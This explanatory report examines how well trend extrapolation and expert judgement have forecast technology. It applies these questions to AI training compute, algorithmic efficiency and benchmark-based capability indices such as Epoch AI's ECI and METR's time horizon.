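- Nuclear weapons exploited newly discovered physics, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in today's terms (2018 dollars). Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.
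- The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought such a ship would be a good idea. It lost money for years.
- The first telegraph cables across the Atlantic owed much to one persistent businessman, Cyrus Field, who kept raising money after repeated failures.
- The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liners. Aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years, but none of that progress could affect the Atlantic record until one had a range of about 1,600 miles.

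A trend in the range of aeroplanes might have given warning of the 1919 flight, though a trend in ship speeds would not have. Anyone who knew which quantity to follow, and what level it had to reach, could have roughly estimated the date of the flight, but no trend would have helped in Brunel's case.

The size of a jump also depends on what is measured. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message. That was a huge advance on a ship, which took more than a week, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by sea. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the even steeper curve that British warship sizes had been following.

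Past technologies provide some evidence that broader measures are steadier. AI Impacts found that 13 of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the height of buildings, had a jump equal to at least ten years' worth of progress. Only two of six trends closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, had such a jump. The samples are small, and a measure can be close to a product's purpose without averaging over many things. But the pattern is consistent with inventors being able to push one feature to an extreme more easily than they can improve the whole product.

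Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition around 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the field's main competition and helped to start the current boom. Neither result is very reassuring for AI forecasters. The researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare with AlexNet's. Ten years is also a very high threshold in this field, since a jump of nine years would make AI forecasts badly wrong without counting as a discontinuity.

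Some inventions also changed the slope of a trend. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new family of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A forecaster who treated the jump as a one-off and went back to the old slope would have been wrong again within a few years.

### Trend lines and expert judgement

Most technology forecasts have come from experts rather than formulas. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked old predictions of both kinds against what happened. Of nine attributes that might affect accuracy, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate overall and best at predicting when something would happen. Experts were better at predicting whether it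 would happen at all, with the most predictions that eventually came true. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the project behind the study checked 310 forecasts, and a follow-up that checked 1,055 again found that numerical trends did better than opinion.

Trend methods may have done better than experts partly because they were used on easier questions. Forecasters can extrapolate a trend only where someone has recorded one, and things that people record every year tend to change gradually. Experts get the other questions, including most of those about whether an invention will work. A fair comparison would test both on the same questions.

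*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reached a much more favorable conclusion about experts. Ten senior US Army scientists graded 81 predictions about the year 2020 from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The predictions came from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel, and their average grade was 0.76. By comparison, Fye and colleagues found that only 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14% of longer ones.

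Much of the gap comes from how the studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if anyone in any technologically developed country had built and tested the system by 2020, even if that had happened much earlier. Their scoring mostly measured whether a technology arrived, while Fye and colleagues' mostly measured whether the timing was right. Together, the studies support the view that experts can often name technologies that will arrive but can't predict well when they will.

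But 0.76 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because predicting that a much-discussed weapon will exist somewhere within 25 years may not take much insight. The list even includes contradictory predictions. For example, one source expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft, and another expected none on any ground or air platform. Such a pair will average about half marks whatever happens. The score also omits the most important cases for judging whether breakthroughs are foreseeable. Kott and Perconti point out that they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone on their list predicting them.

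Both studies found that forecasts about information technology did better than others. In Kott and Perconti's data, predictions about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65. For an older review, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel graded 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communications. Albright attributed the difference to the steady trends in cost and capability that computing already had in 1967. If he was right, a good trend also improves forecasts of particular inventions, at least by showing which will soon be affordable.

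### What carries over to AI

These tests were done on technologies that had succeeded. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They used each technology's whole data series to decide, so they had information that a forecaster at the time would not have had. In the early years of nuclear power, nobody knew to exclude it, and experts underestimated its cost by a factor of about three for decades. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, which seldom exist for failed products. Such a sample can miss technologies like hydrogen and carbon capture, which grew far more slowly than forecasters expected. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they removed half of their technologies at random, but that check can't correct for technologies that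 were never in the sample.

AI forecasters make a similar selection whenever they choose which trend to extend, because benchmarks on which scores rise steadily get much more attention than those on which scores stall or jump around. Forecasters can avoid this by choosing the trends first and checking later how they turned out.

The technologies in the sample are also unlike AI. About three quarters of the 53 are chemicals and metals, and only five improved by roughly 30% a year or more: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Most AI trends are short as well. The ECI has risen at its present rate only since September 2024, so a forecaster has about two years of data. If the index behaves like a random walk, the typical error five years ahead is about 50% larger with two years of data (m = 2) than with ten. Frequent model releases do not help much, because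 the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points and the time between them.

Cost also differs from capability because a cost series tracks the price of something people can already make, such as a watt of solar capacity. The nearest equivalent in AI is the price of having a model do a task that models can already do. A forecaster could extend that price trend to estimate when an existing ability will become cheap enough for everyone to use, but not when a new ability will appear. The jumps that Grace and her colleagues found were nearly all in measures of performance, such as speed, height or explosive power. Smoothly falling costs are therefore weak evidence that capabilities rise smoothly.

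A smooth cost curve also doesn't identify which design will win. The transistor series spans the change from separate components to integrated circuits, and a forecaster could have extended it without foreseeing that change or who would make it. Even when two competing designs are known, a steady trend can leave the winner in doubt. Farmer and Lafond consider a rival to solar panels that costs a third as much in 2013 and on average gets no cheaper. The cost of solar falls by about 10% a year, so in their central forecast it becomes cheaper than the rival in about 2024. Their formula gives a 95% chance that solar will be cheaper in 2030 than it was in 2013, but only a 72% chance that it will be cheaper than the rival by then, even if the rival's price stays constant.

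## Forecasting compute and algorithmic efficiency

Compute is the AI trend that most resembles those cost series, because it comes from manufactured chips in buildings that take years to construct. The compute that goes into one model is a product of four quantities:

training compute = the laboratory's chips × share given to the run × operations per second per chip × running time

Training compute is the machine's performance multiplied by the length of the run, so its annual growth factor is the product of theirs. *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, Superintelligence's summary of a 2025 study by Epoch AI, reports that the leading machines had 1.6 times as many chips each year and 2.5 times the performance, so performance per chip must also have grown about 1.6-fold. Epoch AI also found that training runs grew longer by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% range 1.3 to 1.5).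 Faster machines and longer runs together give 2.5 × 1.4, or 3.5 times as much training compute each year.

Epoch AI estimates that the actual growth since 2020 has been about fivefold a year, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. That leaves a factor of 1.4 a year unexplained. Companies may have given a larger share of their chips to single runs, or the datasets may not match. A company can change that share without building or buying anything, unlike the other three quantities.

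### Total compute a year or two ahead

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build. A company that wants one in late 2028 has to find land, power and chips now, so forecasters can count the projects already under way. The largest known site in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the standard unit). Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate the record would be about 6 million by January 2028. The construction schedule is probably the better guide, since a rival site of 6 million would already have to be well under way.

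The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, partly because companies are spending more and partly because chips are improving. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*. Their plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, or 80% more, according to figures Fortune published that October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*. Epoch finds that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. Multiplying the growth in spending (1.8) by the growth in performance per dollar (1.49) gives 2.7, close to the 2.5-fold growth in computing power sold, although not all of the money goes on chips.

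Projections made a few months ahead have done well:

- In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expected the world's AI compute to roughly triple during the year, as it had in 2025. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported growth of 2.6 times over a year. If the two figures measure the same thing, the miss was about two months of growth.
- The May article also reported that Colossus 2 was due to expand to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. It had 1.5 million by November.
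- *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included figures for compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, judged that compute growth was mostly on pace, with a possible exception for the largest training run.

Choosing the wrong stretch of history causes bigger errors. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI compute capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). The later estimate of 2.5 is outside that range, mainly because the earlier period includes 2023, when the launch of ChatGPT led to a rush for chips and new capacity grew about sixfold. Over two years, capacity would grow 10.9-fold at the higher rate and 6.3-fold at the lower one, a difference of about seven months' growth at the lower rate. Epoch AI also sees signs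 of further slowing since 2024, though they are not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips.

Forecasts further ahead remain untested. In late 2025, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* forecast the power capacity of the world's very large data centres, including those not used for AI. Capacity was 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86. The experts' figure implies an increase of 56 gigawatts, or 17% a year. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI alone will account for about a fifth of the expected increase with three years left in the forecast period, so the panel's forecasts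 look low.

But the present growth in compute can't last very long either. Epoch estimated in May that total AI capital spending would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that investment by five of the largest companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Leading laboratories have been able to grow faster than the industry because they started small. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will reach 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the industry.

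Longer training runs will also stop helping. Epoch calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that on current trends companies will reach that limit around 2027 (90% range 2025 to 2029). Longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4 to the fivefold growth in training compute, so without them growth would be 3.6-fold. Forecasters can therefore see two reasons for a trend break several years ahead, which is more warning than they usually got from the cost data in the last section, although the date still depends on how much investors will spend.

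### The largest training run

OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Yet GPT-5, its August 2025 flagship model, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

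Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal to a change in how best to use training compute. Companies first pretrain a language model to predict a huge body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Before September 2024, most models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then reasoning methods made extra post-training so productive that a company could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needed only $20 million and $2 million.

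OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it didn't because that would have taken more time, experiments and training data than the company had, with Anthropic ahead in coding and customers impatient for a model called GPT-5. Trends in chips or power don't measure any of these factors. OpenAI's spending on research compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. Final runs use only part of the total, so they can shrink while the total grows.

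The best models at other companies lagged the trend too. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of them used less than three times its training compute, while fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times. Compute growing at that rate triples in eight months, so they were nearly two years behind. The largest run by any company stayed closer to the trend, because xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But Grok 4 was still the largest known run in mid-2026, when a run on trend would have been about five times as large. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026, with "extremely wide uncertainty", that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's.

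Evidence since then suggests that the largest runs are growing again. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov estimates from the available hardware that the biggest models of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 was probably one of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 possibly another. That would be 2.6 times the compute used for Grok 4, a level the old trend would have reached in about February 2026. In August, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* reported unconfirmed leaks that GPT-6 Astra had about 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Both reports fit Epoch's September 2025 forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. However, neither is an official disclosure, and a parameter count alone does not determine compute. Nesov also expects slower growth from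 here, with the largest runs growing 15-fold in the two years to 2028 (3.9 times a year) and 11-fold in the three years after that (2.2 times a year).

### A less useful indicator

Even if forecasters knew exactly how much compute the largest training run used, they could infer less from it about AI ability now than in 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. At the same time, laboratories were doing much more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and letting models use more compute to answer each question. Training compute excludes the compute used to answer questions, and by 2025 OpenAI was dividing its chips about equally between serving customers and research.

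The split of compute between pretraining and post-training also shifted very quickly. By one estimate that Epoch cites, companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months. After that, another tenfold increase would make the whole run more than five times as expensive. Post-training, which had added little to the cost of a run, would then face the same limits as other sources of progress. This is why Epoch expected a return to larger runs.

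The October 2026 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, by METR, gives more recent evidence that AI ability can improve faster without faster growth in training compute. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 times and 3 times were both plausible. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Earlier in the year, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had suggested that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos. METR's finding is evidence against that explanation for the faster pace, although a single model could still have had an unusually large training run.

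Secrecy makes forecasting harder still. Epoch AI's published trend is still fivefold growth since 2020, but it mostly describes the period before the break, because Epoch had little data on closed models after early 2025. Epoch labels many of its compute estimates for individual models low-precision, and it inferred the compute of Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores. An estimate made this way can't be used to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, because the method relies on that relationship. It is also a weak basis for laws that set thresholds in FLOP. A forecast of total compute, by contrast, can draw on chipmakers' accounts, companies' spending and the size of buildings.

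### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same result with less compute. If a method needs only a third as much, its efficiency gain is 3, and researchers often multiply the two to get a single measure:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, reviews estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency has improved. Two come from studies by Ho and colleagues in 2024 and 2025, one from Scher (2025) and one from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). The estimates mostly concern pretraining.

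| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6× | 2–50× (95%, across model families) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Ho's overall guess, with post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

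These ranges are far wider than the one for compute. Over two years, growth of 4 to 6 times a year multiplies training compute by 16 to 36, while growth of 2 to 50 times a year multiplies efficiency by 4 to 2,500. So almost all the uncertainty about effective compute comes from algorithms and data. Ho adds that his guess might change from day to day.

Researchers often estimate algorithmic progress by comparing models of similar ability and measuring how much the compute needed to train them fell over time. Few models have both a known release date and known training compute, so an estimate can rest on a single pair, which may give an absurd result. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, roughly matched it and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Statistical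 models avoid such results by relying on stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

The price of a fixed level of performance is easier to observe. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that it had fallen by 47% a quarter for three years, or about 13-fold a year, according to the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Cheaper chips explain a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of nearly nine comes from better training, more efficient ways of running models and changes in what companies charge. A forecaster can extend the price trend without knowing how much each contributed, but can't use it to predict what would happen if one of them stopped.

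### A few large innovations

If efficiency came from hundreds of small, unrelated improvements, their good and bad luck would largely cancel, as in the averaging formula above. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing one component at a time from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the switch to a new basic design, gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM, the kind of network researchers used before 2017. The Ho study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

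Gundlach and his colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the gap widened with scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest accuracy and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that avoidable error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ for the old design and C⁻ᵇ for the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. The new design can match the old one using compute proportional to C^(a/b), so

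efficiency gain ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

The gain of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows with compute, even if nobody invents anything. The researchers assumed that compute grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the gain rises by 63% a year, which means it scales with compute to the power of about 0.35. Measured against ordinary Transformers, the same series of models has a constant gain of 2. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the baseline is stated.

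When its results are extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the study accounts for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, contributed another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total, and the Transformer alone makes up 72%. Because the gain is so concentrated, uncertainty about individual innovations averages out very little. If each innovation's contribution were independently uncertain by the same percentage, the formula for unequal firms implies that the total would be about 75% as uncertain as a single innovation, compared with 32% for ten equal contributions.

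If this account is right, measured efficiency rose smoothly because compute did. Errors in the compute and efficiency forecasts would then reinforce each other. With an exponent of 0.35, if compute came in at half its forecast one year, effective compute would be 39% of its forecast rather than 50%. The next large gain might also depend on another new design, and two examples in a decade are too few to estimate when it will come.

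The evidence for this account is far from conclusive. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the conclusions are about models trained with about 100,000 times as much compute. The exponent might change between those scales, or better-tuned LSTMs might close some of the gap. Epoch AI also objects in its review that models improved during a recent year in which training compute hardly grew, which better data would explain more easily than this account does.

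To test the effect of data directly, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with different combinations of publicly known training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data gave a gain of 12 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7. Filtering and cleaning text involves many small steps, so this result is more favourable to the averaging view. But data may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

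In both experiments, the combined improvements delivered about a third of the gain that the separate results implied. Multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 gives 44, but the newest recipe and data together gained 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach and his colleagues' separate results implied a gain of 21.7, but they measured 7.9. A forecaster who counts innovations one by one will therefore tend to expect too much.

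Many small improvements can still add up when the task stays fixed. 4o4 AI's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up that averages less than 5% per record. Some of the speed-up came from tuning for one task on particular hardware, but at least one technique, an optimizer called Muon, was later used to train much larger models.

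Few innovations that succeed in small models work as well in large ones. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests can also understate an innovation's value. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM was modest in small models and grew with scale. A laboratory may have to spend heavily before it can tell which of its ideas will matter as much as the Transformer, and outside forecasters will usually find out later.

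## Forecasting overall capability scores

Forecasters can extend a trend in model scores without knowing which ideas will work. Scores reflect the combined effect of compute, data and algorithms, so forecasters don't have to estimate each one separately. But a score has to stay meaningful long enough to show a trend, and scores on a single benchmark rarely do.

### Why single benchmarks saturate

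Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve over time. They stay near zero while the tasks are far too hard, climb quickly once models can do about half of them, and flatten out near 100%. The length of the climb depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty separate models finely, but only over a narrow range of ability. Questions that vary widely in difficulty cover a wider range, but the results are noisy when there are few questions at each level.

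Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal average difficulty, ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks). For a model's score to go from 20% to 80%, its ECI has to rise by about 13 points for ARC-AGI and about 35 for WeirdML. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the first rise takes eleven months and the second takes two and a half years. The table applies the same curves to a frontier that rises by exactly 14 points every year.

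| Year | ECI | Expected ARC-AGI score | Expected WeirdML score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 2 | 131 | 5% | 25% |
| 3 | 145 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 159 | 95% | 75% |
| 5 | 173 | 99.7% | 90% |

A forecaster who expects each year's gain on ARC-AGI to equal the previous year's would forecast 10% for year 3, when the actual score is 50%. Her forecast of 95% for year 4 would be exactly right, but her forecast for year 5 would be 140%, which is above the maximum possible score. On WeirdML, the same method never misses by more than about ten percentage points.

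OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (a later and harder version of the puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. These benchmarks can't measure much further improvement.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

The ECI uses a formula that psychologists developed for comparing students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

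C is the model's ability, which is its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should get 50%. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.21 and 0.08, so for a model with an ECI of 150:

- ARC-AGI: 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%.
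- WeirdML: 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, which gives 59%.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate abilities from scores. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a new one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 0.1. Then a model that scores 73% on either benchmark has an ability 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 27% has an ability 10 points below it.

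- Model A gets 73% on the old benchmark, so its ability is 140.
- Model A gets 27% on the new one, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 150.
- Model B gets 73% on the new benchmark, so its ability is 160.

Model B is therefore 20 points better than model A. On the old benchmark, B would score about 95%, which is too close to the ceiling for a precise measurement. The comparison works only because somebody tested model A on both benchmarks.

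Epoch AI's *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so Epoch AI estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together from the scores alone. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The method makes no assumption about release dates or training compute, so if the frontier rises in a straight line, that pattern isn't built into the formula.

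### METR's time horizon

METR uses nearly the same curve, but it measures difficulty directly, in human working time. It gave skilled people a range of software tasks, from actions that take seconds to projects that take many hours, and recorded how long they needed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose h is four hours and β is 0.6. A one-hour task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77%. To reach 80%, the task has to be as short as 48 minutes. This is why horizons at 80% success are so much shorter than horizons at 50%.

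The logarithm of h corresponds to C in the ECI, so a steady doubling of the horizon is equivalent to a steady rise in points. METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth became 40% faster around October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a doubling corresponded to about 5 ECI points when the index began. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months.

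METR estimated a 50% horizon of just under five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The two models are 5 points apart on the ECI, so the rule of thumb roughly held. If the horizon has kept doubling every four to five months, it reached 50 or 60 hours by December 2026. Few of METR's tasks take a person that long, so the time horizon is also reaching the limit of what those tasks can measure.

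### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up and which kind of curve would have forecast it best. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure, with the score as a function of time in years.

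| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump and change slope |
| Bent line | A straight line with at most one break | Can change once, at any date |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by a fixed amount each year |
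| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

The researchers used expanding-window backtests, like those described earlier for cost curves. For the ECI, the first test used scores up to June 2024, and each later test added one observation. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, but they also looked at horizons from the next release to a year. Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so they prepared the data in four ways, some of which gave every day equal weight. They also dropped observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

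Progress had clearly accelerated since 2023 on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the jump and steeper slope mentioned in the last section, did best. A single straight line did best on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories have not trained their models for. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change in the trend.

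Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, and six months is too short to choose between them. Suppose the frontier is rising by 14 points a year and this pace rises by 3 points every year. After six months, the frontier would be only 0.4 points above a straight line, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. After five years, it would be 37.5 points above, or 2.7 years of progress at the original pace.

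The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. The researchers withheld later scores when they fitted each curve, but they chose the curves in 2026, when they already knew about reasoning models. In August 2024, nobody would have drawn a separate line for a kind of model that no company had released. The study is good evidence that the trend broke, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could have forecast the break.

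### The cost of extending the old line

Epoch AI's earlier analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. It fitted two straight segments that had to meet. The best place for the bend was 8 April 2024, when the frontier's pace went from 8.3 points a year (90% range 6 to 11) to 15.5 (13 to 18). On a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters, the bent line beat a single straight line in 90% of resampled datasets. Someone who had extended the old line for two years would have been well short:

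- Expected gain: 2 × 8.3 = 16.7 points.
- Gain at the new pace: 2 × 15.5 = 30.9 points.
- Shortfall: 14.2 points, or eleven months of progress at the new pace.

Later scores are consistent with this calculation. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 Turbo held the record in April 2024 with a score of 127.6. Adding 16.7 points gives a forecast of 144.3 for April 2026. The actual record by then was GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6, so the forecast would have been about 14 points too low.

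This assumes that the forecaster knew the old pace, which was far from obvious at the time. GPT-4 had led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and GPT-4 Turbo was only 1.4 points better than GPT-4 from 13 months earlier. A forecaster who extended the trend from those 13 months would have expected a score of about 130 in April 2026 and missed by 28 points. The ECI and the time horizon both date from 2025, after the break, so nobody could have made either forecast at the time, and all the backtests across the break are reconstructions.

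Fitting separate lines makes the forecast error even larger. In the September data, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other line on 12 September 2024, and the gap grows by 7.8 points a year. After two years, the gap is 20 points, which equals 17 months of progress at the new pace.

### Whether one laboratory can change the total

The break is a good test of the idea that individual surprises have little effect on an aggregate trend. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, the record score was 130. o1-mini scored 136.6, and the full o1 scored 142.7 in December. In just over three months, one company had raised the record by 12.7 points, which would have taken a year and a half at the earlier pace.

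Epoch AI's scores also show where the frontier would have stood if nobody had counted OpenAI's models.

| Date | Record | Record without OpenAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2024 | 130.0 | 130.0 | 0 |
| 31 December 2024 | 142.7 | 135.2 | 7.5 |
| 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 144.6 | 0 |
| 31 December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.1 | 2.0 |
| 30 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.5 | 0 |

OpenAI's advance raised the record score immediately, because the record depends only on the best model. The change lasted because other companies caught up within months. DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-mini in January 2025, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 in March. Without OpenAI's models, the record would still have risen by 32 points between September 2024 and June 2026, or about 18 a year. Having several laboratories therefore didn't keep the record on its old trend, because they all adopted the same kind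 of method.

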